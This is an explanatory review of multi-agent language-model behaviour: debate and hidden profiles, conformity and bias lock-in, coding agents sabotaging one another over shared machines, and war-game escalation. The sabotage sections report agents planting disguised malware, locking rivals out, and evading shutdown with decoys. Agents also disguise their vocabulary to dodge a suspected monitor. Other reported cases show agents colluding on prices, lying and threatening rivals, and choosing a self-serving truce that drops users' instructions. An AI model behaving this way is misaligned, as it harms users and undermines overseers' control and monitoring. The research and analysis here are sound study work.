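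Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four Claude agents discussed choices such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then voted between two options. In 400 runs per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

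Four agents choosing by coin toss would produce a majority for the better option in 31% of runs, if ties count as failures, so most of the models did about as well as chance, or worse. Dividing the group's error rate by the single agent's would give a huge amplification factor here, mainly because the single agent hardly ever failed.

This can happen even if no agent says anything false. Anthropic compares the result with studies of people, who often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't press it once the group seems to agree. The single agent also had an easier task, because it didn't have to find out what anyone else knew. The test therefore measures how much worse agents do when information is split among them, and doesn't show that these groups would have done better without talking.

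Making agents trust a lone dissenter more would help with hidden profiles but would also make them easier to deceive. Anthropic tested deception by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and the agent did better if it worked out which scout to distrust. A general instruction to be more sceptical would help in that case but hurt with hidden profiles.

### When debate helps

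Mixing models can help a great deal, but not reliably. When Bertalanič and Fortuna combined five Llama agents with five Ministral agents, the team scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50.0% with self-correction. Debates among copies of either model scored at most 39.3%. On MMLU-Hard, however, the mixed team did worse with debate than with self-correction, as did a team of Qwen and Llama agents on both sets of questions. These were single runs of 100 questions.

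A stronger model may also benefit more from debate. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, debate raised accuracy on 100 MMLU-Hard questions from 86% for the initial vote to 90%, a gain of four questions. On 100 GSM-Hard questions, it lowered accuracy from 73% to 72%.

Debate is most likely to help when agents can check an answer, because a right answer then has an advantage that doesn't depend on how many agents hold it. Choi and colleagues tested an idealised debate in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it until the end. This raised the accuracy of five-round debates on formal logic from 50% to 68%. The method required knowing the right answers in advance, but a calculator, a software test or a proof checker could serve a similar purpose on some tasks.

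Using the majority's answer as a substitute works less well. In one version, agents that already agreed with the majority kept their answer. In another, agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both versions made Qwen's debates more accurate, but their best average was 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% for voting without debate.

### Choosing who reads whom

When Bertalanič and Fortuna cut the number of teammates each agent reads from nine to two, debate still did no better than self-correction. Choosing the teammates carefully looks more promising. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, then selects which teammates each agent should read after each round. A second controller adjusts how random each agent's next answer will be. They rewarded both controllers during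 training when the group's final answer was right.

With agents based on Qwen3-8B, the average results were:

| Method | Mathematics | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 65.2% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Debate with the controllers | 72.3% | 73.7% |

This is good evidence that a well-organised discussion can beat a vote. The controllers were trained on one set of mathematics problems and one set of other questions, but they also helped on sets not used in training. They used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate, though more than twice as many as voting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, average accuracy in mathematics was 62.6% with the controllers, compared with 49.3% for ordinary debate. Wu and colleagues didn't compare that result with a plain vote, so a vote alone might achieve some of the gain.

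### Protecting a minority that is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to recover correct answers that lose the vote. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions and ended up split two to one on 686 of them. The minority was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%), so always siding with it would do far more harm than good.

He and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to decide when to overturn the vote, based on features of the debate such as how much agreement each side received and whether the minority introduced new arguments. It overturned 39 votes correctly and nine wrongly, a gain of 1.71 percentage points across the questions. When GPT-4o read the debates and acted as judge, it overturned 70 votes correctly but 94 wrongly, a loss of 1.37 points. The researchers attribute this loss to blind spots that the judge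 shares with the debaters.

The classifier's gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tuned its cut-off for each benchmark on the same predictions they used to score it. With one cut-off for all benchmarks, also chosen afterwards, the gain was 1.08 points. The classifier did best on school mathematics, where a minority can point to the exact step where the others went wrong. All 11 of its reversals there were correct.

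Telling agents to think independently is simpler, but it reduces good influence along with bad unless someone already knows which agents should ignore the others. When Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the fifth of agents most likely to switch answers, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When they instead used the answer key to select agents that were right but at high risk of switching, accuracy in that group rose by 14.6 points.

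Having agents answer alone before talking, another common recommendation, doesn't stop them from later abandoning a right answer. Agents in nearly all these debates already did this, including the debates that went badly. The main benefit is a set of independent answers to count. A group could accept the answer when all the agents agree and hold a discussion only when they differ. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the agents would then have discussed about a fifth of the questions. This rule would fail on hidden profiles, where every agent may start with the same wrong answer because each has only one of the facts that favour the right one.

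## Small individual biases that become group norms

Some group decisions have no right answer, such as agreeing on a folder name or choosing between two equally good candidates. Researchers can't detect conformity in these decisions by measuring accuracy, as they can in debates with a correct answer, so they compare the group's choice with what its members would choose alone. Sometimes a group chooses an option almost unanimously even though its members, asked alone, have only a slight preference for it or no preference.

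### A game with two names

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies how small individual biases become group norms using the naming game. On each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent then learns its partner's word and remembers its last five encounters. The instructions tell agents to maximise their own points and don't mention the rest of the group, so any group-wide agreement comes from these private meetings. Memory creates a feedback loop because an agent's word influences what its partner later chooses with others, and those choices eventually influence the first agent.

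Each group consisted of copies of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B. The 11 word pairs, such as he/she and short/tall, came from a test of social bias. Each agent remembered at most five encounters, so its memory could be in only 1,365 states. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of thousands of agents without calling the model each time. The simulations closely matched runs with the real models.

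One study defined individual bias as an agent's preference when its memory is empty, and collective bias as the share of runs in which the group settled on a word. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened an existing preference and sometimes created one where agents had been neutral. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

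A reversal is possible because the empty memory is only one of the 1,365 states. An agent might slightly prefer one word on its first turn but lean towards the other whenever its recent encounters are mixed, which happens many times. Testing a single agent before it has interacted with others can therefore miss the bias that decides the outcome. For her/his, the four models had nearly identical individual leanings, yet Phi-4 and QwQ groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

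### More agents, less luck

GPT-4o showed no individual preference between "White" and "African", but its groups favoured "African" more reliably as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a group of three, a couple of chance matches can fill every agent's memory with the same word. In a group of 1,000, chance matches largely cancel out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories determines the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with the pair short/tall to about 10,000 for QwQ with Black/White. Group size also had an effect when agents gave short reasons for their choices.

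Large groups of Llama agents never settled on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", Flint and colleagues' equations show that agreement on either word is unstable, so a group close to agreement drifts back to a mixture of the two.

Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean that a group's outcome departs from its members' individual preferences. They say explicitly that this is different from misalignment with human values. It also differs from false consensus, since neither of the words the agents choose between is false.

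### Agents as spins in a magnet

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) explains lock-in with a theory from magnetism. Each atom in a piece of iron acts like a tiny magnet, called a spin, which in the simplest model points either up or down. Neighbouring spins make each other point the same way, while heat disrupts this alignment. Above a critical temperature, about half the spins point each way. Below it, most point the same way, and even a weak outside magnetic field can determine the direction.

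In Okawa's version, an agent's choice between two options is its spin, conformity is the pull between neighbours, and bias is the outside field. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, plays the role of heat. The group's average choice then follows

m(t + 1) = tanh[(λz × m(t) + h ± γ/2) ÷ T] + η(t)

where

- m(t) is the average choice in round t, counting one option as +1 and the other as −1. Zero is an even split, and the share choosing the first option is (1 + m) ÷ 2.
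- λ (lambda) is conformity, the pull that each agent's choice exerts on another agent.
- z is the average number of other agents that each agent reads.
- h is a leaning that comes from the task, for example towards a better answer.
- γ (gamma) is the strength of the bias, with a plus sign if it favours the first option and a minus sign if it favours the second.
- T is the sampling temperature.
- η (eta) is chance variation, which shrinks as agents read more of the others.
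- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that hardly changes small numbers but keeps every result between −1 and 1.

Physicists call this a mean-field equation because each agent responds to the group's average rather than to particular neighbours. Close to an even split, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so each round multiplies any imbalance by the loop gain, λz ÷ T. As with a false claim passed between cooperating agents, small differences can sustain their own growth only above a threshold, which here is a gain of about one.

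### From 52.5% to 98%

Suppose the leaning, (h ± γ/2) ÷ T, is 0.05. An agent on its own then chooses the favoured option 52.5% of the time. The table leaves out chance and follows two groups that differ only in conformity:

| Round | Share for the favoured option, gain 0.5 | Share for the favoured option, gain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (alone) | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 66.7% |
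| 4 | 54.7% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 54.9% | 97.1% |
| Final level | 55.0% | 98.1% |

The final level is the value of m at which m(t + 1) = m(t). With weak conformity, m = tanh(0.5m + 0.05), which gives m = 0.099. This is almost equal to 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, the level a steady bias reaches in a loop with gain below one. With strong conformity, m = tanh(2m + 0.05), and the group ends at m = 0.962. The S-curve is nearly flat there, so the gain for any further disturbance is only about 0.15. The group is locked in because the effect of one agent changing its mind soon dies out.

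The strongly conforming group has a second resting point at m = −0.952, where 97.6% choose the option that members slightly disfavour. The group ends up there if more than about 52.5% of members start on that side, which can easily happen by chance in a small group. With chance included and the gain held at two, a group of 11 locks in on the favoured option about 61% of the time, compared with about 81% for 100 agents and over 99% for 1,000. This resembles the group-size effect in the naming game, although the rules are different.

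Most of the shift in the group of 11 would happen without discussion, since a majority vote among 11 agents that never talk would pick the favoured option 57% of the time. Discussion mainly changes how united the group looks, because it can turn a six-to-five split into near-unanimity.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found both resting points in real models. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions by showing an agent everyone else's opinion and asking for its own. The same tanh curve fitted almost all the responses. On more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, conformity was strong enough and bias weak enough that a group could stay locked in the opinion it was biased against. De Marzo and colleagues call this state "collective misalignment", because the group holds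 the opposite of the opinion it would reach if it started evenly split.

Lock-in can also outlast its cause. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues flipped the opinion of a Gemma group of 50 by adding 35 agents that never changed theirs. The group kept the new opinion after those agents were removed. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect, because Gemma's own preference was strong enough to return the group to its original opinion.

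### How well the equation fits

Okawa tested the theory on two artificial tasks with no right answer: choosing between the letters O and I, and assigning a job to either Jane or John. Okawa could add bias in small steps by making one answer slightly more likely whenever the model chose a word. As the theory predicts, weak biases grew into near-unanimity at low temperatures but grew much less at high ones. The change was gradual, as expected for a group of 11, because only very large groups have a sharp transition.

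At a temperature of 1.2, the predicted final consensus was usually within the experimental uncertainty. However, Okawa had estimated conformity and bias from how the groups' choices changed between rounds, so this mostly shows that the equation can describe the debates. In a harder test, Okawa made predictions for three-agent groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, using only values measured in groups of copies of a single model, and the predictions were close.

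The two more realistic tasks support the general pattern but are a weaker test of the equation. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano planned how to invest $10,000, and bias was the share they put into US assets. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of answers written by those two models, and bias was a preference for their own model's answers. Groups reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds at a temperature of 0.1, but were less biased and performed better at higher temperatures.

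### Agreement without influence

Low temperature makes agents agree even if they ignore each other. A model that picks Jane 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick her 98% of the time at 0.1, because lowering the temperature strengthens the model's existing preference. Some near-unanimous groups may therefore reflect correlated errors more than amplification. Okawa's fits also suggest this for GPT models on the Jane/John task. The models' estimated conformity was negative, meaning they tended to move away from the group's choice, yet GPT-4.1 Nano groups still became nearly unanimous at low temperatures.

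Bias that grows after the first round, as in the investment and judging tasks, is better evidence of feedback, though a control group of agents that each reconsider alone would make the evidence stronger.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the two causes, shared bias and neighbours' influence, separately in three small open models. Each agent on a square grid saw its four neighbours' yes-or-no states and chose its own. Shared bias was much stronger in all three models. Llama 3.1 8B responded most to its neighbours, but De Nobili's estimates imply that at the lowest temperature it would pick its preferred answer about 94% of the time even if all four neighbours had chosen the other. De Nobili warns that different prompt wording could change the balance considerably. De Marzo and colleagues found much more conformity using other prompts and mostly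 larger models.

Raising the temperature also reduces conformity less reliably than the equation predicts. Because the equation divides by T, conformity should be five times weaker at 0.5 than at 0.1, but De Marzo and colleagues found no significant difference between those settings. Flint and colleagues' main results also held at different temperatures.

### Whether mixing agents helps

Diversity among agents should damp the feedback loop because they respond differently to the same majority. If one model switches at a slight majority and another only at a large one, the group's average response is less steep than the first model's alone. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out.

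Okawa's mixed trios agreed less than groups of copies. Across the range of added biases, final consensus in groups of copies ran from −0.7 to 0.5, meaning up to 85% of agents chose one option or up to 75% chose the other. In mixed groups it ran from −0.5 to 0.2, or up to 75% and 60% respectively. These are averages over 20 runs, so some lock-in may not be visible in them. For example, the average would be zero if half the groups unanimously chose Jane and half unanimously chose John.

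Okawa tested the effect on decisions by mixing temperatures instead of models. The table compares groups whose agents all ran at 1.5 with groups whose temperatures varied around it:

| Task and measure | Same temperature | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Investment: bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
| Investment: return above the market | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Judging: bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
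| Judging: agreement with people | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

All four measures improved, but only slightly. Bias fell by about 2% in each task, and the error ranges overlap on every measure except investment bias, where they barely separate. The investment returns cover only five weeks. The mixed groups also seem to have differed in size from those in the first experiment, with six investors instead of ten and ten judges instead of six. These results are encouraging, but they are not strong evidence that mixing temperatures improves decisions.

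Mixing strong and weak models may just give the strong one more influence. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, had 12 copies of a larger model and 12 of a smaller one play a naming game with meaningless labels. Each model started with its own label in memory. The larger model's label won 67% of runs in the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81% with Claude and 83% with Qwen 3.5. Minegishi and colleagues think this happens because larger models more consistently repeat the most common label in their memory, which makes them less likely to switch. When they mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, fairly close to an even split. A company that adds a few cheap models to a strong one for diversity may therefore still end up with the strong model's bias.

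If each agent reads fewer others, the gain should also fall, and Okawa found weaker group norms with fewer links. In the naming game, though, having fewer links mostly delayed the norm. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents and found that giving each agent only four partners slowed agreement by a factor of up to 12. But in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won regardless of topology.

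### What a team of five can use

Okawa notes that the debates were simplified. Agents had short memories and no expert roles, and they read either all the other agents or a random selection of them. The theory also reduces their long answers to two options, and the study covered only four tasks. Flint and colleagues likewise used copies of one model that could all meet each other, and they caution that the biases they measured are specific to this game.

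A real team may differ in all these ways. If a legal agent and a finance agent hold different documents, neither has much reason to follow the group's average opinion, because one fact in a document can outweigh the opinions of four colleagues. The theory allows for a bias towards a better answer, but its agents exchange only choices, so it can't represent one agent persuading the others with evidence. A team of five is also unlikely to show the sharp threshold or the near-certain outcomes of a group of thousands. Its result may change between runs, so a single test reveals little about its bias.

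The operators of a small team of agents can measure gain by logging how the split changes from one round to the next over many similar decisions. If even splits stay even on average but 60–40 splits tend to become 70–30, the imbalance has doubled and the gain is about two. If even splits regularly tip the same way, the agents share a leaning. The operators should also record the first, independent votes, because a unanimous final vote may have started as three against two.

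A company that uses many small panels can end up with a large overall bias. Suppose 10,000 separate panels of 11 agents each choose between two equally qualified candidates, with the same slight leaning and a gain of two. Single agents would favour one type of candidate in about 5,250 cases, and the panels in about 6,100. Each panel would look confident, but thousands would confidently choose the other type, so the bias would be visible only in the combined results.

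## Coding agents that sabotage each other over shared resources

Agents that share a computer can affect each other without exchanging messages. When one changes a file, restarts a program or fills a queue, the others see the effect but usually not the reason, so an agent whose work disappears has to guess why. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, copies of every model tested soon guessed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other.

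### Three copies, one program

In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked from separate virtual machines. A fourth machine held the Python backend of an online service, the part that users don't see. One copy had to migrate this backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Since the backend could end up in only one of the three languages, at most one copy could finish its job. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed each for four hours.

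In simplified form, the feedback loop works like this:

1. The Rust agent installs its new version on the shared machine.
2. The Go agent, which is only doing its own job, replaces it with a Go version.
3. The Rust agent finds its work gone. No message explains the change, so it suspects deliberate interference.
4. It reinstalls its version and adds a defence, such as a script that shuts down whatever takes its place.
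5. The Go agent now sees its own work disappear repeatedly, which looks even more like an attack. It builds a stronger defence, and the Rust agent is back at step 3.

The mistake in step 3 is unusual because it is self-fulfilling. An outdated notice about a data source stays outdated however many agents believe it, so checking the source can expose the error. But by step 5, someone really is sabotaging the Go agent, and the machine's logs would show it. The agent is wrong only about the motive, which the logs don't record. Escalation between simulated states in war games can also start with a defensive move that looks like aggression.

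A fight, like a false claim, grows more easily when more agents can react to it. If each hostile act provokes each of the other agents to retaliate with probability p, hostilities grow when p is above one half for three agents, or above one quarter for five. An agent can lower p by treating an incident as a possible accident, but a script that shuts down rival programs responds every time. Once several agents have automated their defences, they react to each other automatically, as the two booksellers' pricing programs did.

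The tactics also became harsher. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic calls this "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". With three agents, disguises could also draw an uninvolved agent into a fight, because the victim may retaliate against it.

### How the fights ended

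Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. The fourth group contains the episodes that never settled.

Most episodes with the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved after four hours. Episodes with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Of the 120 episodes with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

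That figure describes only the final state. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and made peace, and these episodes count as truces. If the backend had been serving customers, even a short lockout could have interrupted the service. An owner who checked only at the end would see three agents in agreement and might never learn of the fight. A company running such agents should therefore log every lockout, including those that an agent later reverses.

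An agent could also decide to lock out the others after careful reasoning. One Mythos Preview agent noted that cutting off the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless contest that would make the service unusable. The argument has some force, but it applies equally to all three agents, and copies of one model are likely to think of it at about the same time.

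Anthropic concludes that the ability to make peace is separate from other capabilities, and that models that are better at tasks may also use force sooner. The evidence for this is mixed. The way conflicts ended clearly improved between the 4.6 models and Mythos 5, but the more capable models were also good at locking others out before they reached a truce, so capability seems to speed up both the conflict and its resolution. The newer models were also trained differently, so we can't tell from the experiment whether capability or training produced the truces.

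Training can make agents more hostile to each other. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports on Claude after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents and to run a business. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson sees a difficult trade-off, because agents should stick to their assigned goal when a group pressures them to drop it, but an agent that pursues its goal too rigidly may take extreme action against anyone in its way.

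### A truce that two users might not want

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents chose the backend's language by comparing the application's performance in each one. In one episode, the Rust agent proposed this contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be seen choosing measures that suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

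*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that agents can reach such a truce and still fail the people who delegated to them, because two of the three users' instructions are dropped in a deal the users never saw. It therefore recommends that someone other than the agents decide whether a job is complete. At least two users had to be disappointed, since their instructions were incompatible. The problem is that the agents chose the winner, using a test that one of them had proposed. Speed may also have been the wrong criterion, since a company whose programmers all know TypeScript might prefer a slower backend that they can maintain.

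A truce in which the agents stop and ask a person to decide avoids this problem. Anthropic's 98% figure includes both kinds of truce, so it doesn't measure how often the agents left the choice to someone entitled to make it.

### Fighting without contradictory orders

Agents have also sabotaged each other when their jobs were compatible. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes a case found by monitoring the company's own use. Several copies were solving mathematics problems, and a fault in the surrounding software sometimes started them in the same folder, where they shared files and a request limit. Many of the copies shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, in some cases by disguising their programs and launching decoys.

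Some agents also wrongly assumed that a safety filter was stopping them by scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords, so they decided to use disguised vocabulary. This could not stop the real cause, another copy of the agent, but it could have made the agents harder for people to monitor, a problem separate from the original conflict.

The monitoring found only one such case, so these fights seem to be very rare. The case is still important evidence because it involved the same model that nearly always reached a truce in the migration experiment. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired that experiment but doesn't specify which behaviour. It may have been the mathematics case.

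Agents that overwrite each other's work don't always sabotage each other. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes a project in which 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. When they tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini reports wasted effort but no sabotage, although Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that behaved worst in the migration experiment.

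Several differences probably prevented conflict. The copies had the same goal, so a fix by one did not threaten what the others were trying to achieve. Each worked in its own isolated environment and regularly merged its changes with everyone else's, so changes by others were routine. To claim a task, a copy wrote a small file to a shared folder, and if two copies claimed the same task, the second had to choose another.

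Claiming tasks couldn't help with Linux, which was effectively one huge task. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and giving the new compiler only a random selection. If the result failed, the bug had to involve the selected files. The agents could then work in parallel again, fixing different bugs in different files.

Agents can also avoid collisions by keeping to their own files, but then they cooperate less. In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In the 80-agent groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposals to change the shared code), respectively. Few were merged, and agents often abandoned those that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because their agents rarely edited each other's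 files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their work while editing the same files as one another.

Naming one agent as chief executive in the prompt made little difference in the game experiment. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that this agent had no power to cancel work or control a budget. A coordinator that could assign one language before work began would have prevented the migration conflict.

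### Eighteen agents, one branch name

Copies of one model often collide because they make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". These 18 agents chose the same name as soon as they started, whereas agents in the naming game needed repeated meetings to settle on a word.

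Anthropic saw the same thing in more open-ended tasks. In a writing workshop with no set subject, multiple agents in multiple runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents each had to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but this didn't lead them to choose more varied projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

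Agents' tendency to make the same choice is a small nuisance when it produces a duplicate name, but it is more harmful when they all want the same folder or machine, or all stop cooperating at once. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it. The agents settled on one strategy and betrayed each other simultaneously, which sharply reduced their rewards.

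Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use, where they have different histories and don't all run on Claude, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. Staggering their starts might also help, because later agents could see which names and tasks earlier ones had taken.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with requests by setting up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

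An example with ten agents shows why frequent polling is tempting. Suppose the system accepts a fixed number of jobs and picks them at random from the requests:

| Polling rate | Total requests per second | First agent's share of jobs | Each other agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone polls once a second | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| The first agent polls 30 times a second | 39 | 77% | 2.6% |
| Everyone polls 30 times a second | 300 | 10% | 10% |

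The first agent gains a lot by polling faster, and the others then have to do the same to get their share back. In the end, nobody has more jobs than before, but the system handles 30 times as many requests. If rejecting a request also uses capacity, everyone gets fewer jobs.

Correlated behaviour and feedback can both produce this flood. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes it to copies that all made the same locally sensible choice. That could happen without any agent reacting to the others, since each copy might poll 30 times a second from the start. But congestion also creates a feedback loop. One agent's requests cause more rejections for the rest, which gives the rejected agents a reason to ask more often, and their extra requests cause still more rejections. The messages never mention another agent, so an agent may not realise that it is competing with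 anyone.

The totals from a single run can't show how much each cause contributed. Researchers could test this by giving one agent its own queue and varying the share of requests the queue rejects. If the agent polls 30 times a second even when rejections are rare, the flood is mostly correlated behaviour. If it polls more often as the rejection rate rises, congestion is feeding back.

Computer networks commonly deal with congestion by making each sender wait longer after every failure and adding a random delay. The randomness matters especially for copies of one model, because ten agents that all wait exactly two seconds will collide again two seconds later. The system can also enforce a quota for each agent, which works even if the agents' scripts don't wait.

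### What ended the spiral

In many of the successful migration episodes, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then left explanations in text files or notes attached to code changes, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and admitted, "I behaved badly".

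Recognising the other agent's goal interrupts the loop at step 3, where an agent decides what a missing program means. A message helps because it supplies that goal, which the logs don't show. Each agent has instructions that would explain the conflict to the others. This is a little like the hidden-profile test, where groups failed because members didn't share or press what only they knew. Even if the agents understand the conflict, only the owner can decide which language the backend should use.

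Anthropic reports these steps as features of successful episodes and didn't test each one separately. A useful next experiment would tell half the groups at the start that two other agents are working on the same backend. If most of those groups avoided a fight, adding that sentence to the instructions would be a very simple safeguard. Fights also end when agents are passive, but then the most persistent agent gets control of the backend.

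A shared channel can also help agents collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without a direct channel, by using a public list. Communication makes it easier for agents to pursue whatever goal they share, so the people responsible for them should be able to read the channel.

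### No owner to ask

The migration experiment was a stress test in which the researchers gave agents contradictory instructions and enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out, with no owner present to resolve the contradiction. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that these conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the frequency of fights and the 98% truce rate cannot predict what happens in a real company. If an owner were available, an agent could ask why its work had disappeared before building any defences. An agent without administrator rights could still overwrite the backend but would find it much harder to lock anyone out.

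Every episode also used three copies of one Claude model. Copies may escalate in step with each other, but they may find it easier to agree, because an apology or proposal from one is likely to make sense to the rest. A group of different models might start fewer identical defences but find a truce harder to reach. Mythos 5 is also somewhat more likely than many earlier Claude models to consider that it may be in a test, according to Anthropic's system card. This awareness might have encouraged good behaviour, although reducing it didn't change the model's behaviour dramatically in Anthropic's other tests.

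Few published tests show whether newer models do better. Anderson complains that system cards contain hardly any evaluations of how agents behave in groups. The table of contents in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists multi-agent tests only under capabilities and doesn't mention a repeat of the migration conflict. A repeat could include an owner who answers questions after a realistic delay, say 20 minutes, and could record what the agents do while they wait.

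## War games played between language models

The coding agents in the migration experiment could see that their work had disappeared but had to guess why. Hostility is easier to study in a war game, because researchers know which player made each move and can rank it on a scale. Language models have escalated in several such games, occasionally to all-out nuclear war, but the published data don't show how much the models were reacting to each other.

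Each model plays the leader of a state, and a turn usually goes like this:

1. The model reads a description of its state, the crisis and what every side has done so far.
2. It writes some private reasoning.
3. It picks from a fixed menu of actions, which may run from opening talks to a nuclear strike.
4. The program reveals all the moves at once, works out the consequences and adds them to the next turn's prompt.

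The fourth step closes a feedback loop. If both sides tend to answer a hostile move with a harsher one, the loop gain is above one, and a border skirmish can escalate to the most severe action the game allows.

### Eight nations and 27 actions

In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model play eight invented nations for 14 turns. The models they tested, all now obsolete, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, which is GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten games from a neutral start, ten that began after an invasion and ten that began after a cyberattack.

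On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27. Rivera and colleagues scored every action by its severity:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation's escalation score for a turn is the sum of its actions' scores, so one nuclear strike counts as much as 15 acts of posturing. This can make the totals misleading. In games with a neutral start, GPT-4 took no violent actions but averaged 9.78, mostly through posturing. Llama 2 Chat averaged 4.44, although its nations took about six violent actions per game.

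All the models escalated at first, even from a neutral start. Escalation scores were higher at the end than at the beginning for every model and scenario, but most of these increases weren't statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario, an amplification factor (end divided by start) of about 2.6. In some games, the score also rose by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 used them about once per game and GPT-4-Base about 20 times.

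### Twenty-one nuclear crises

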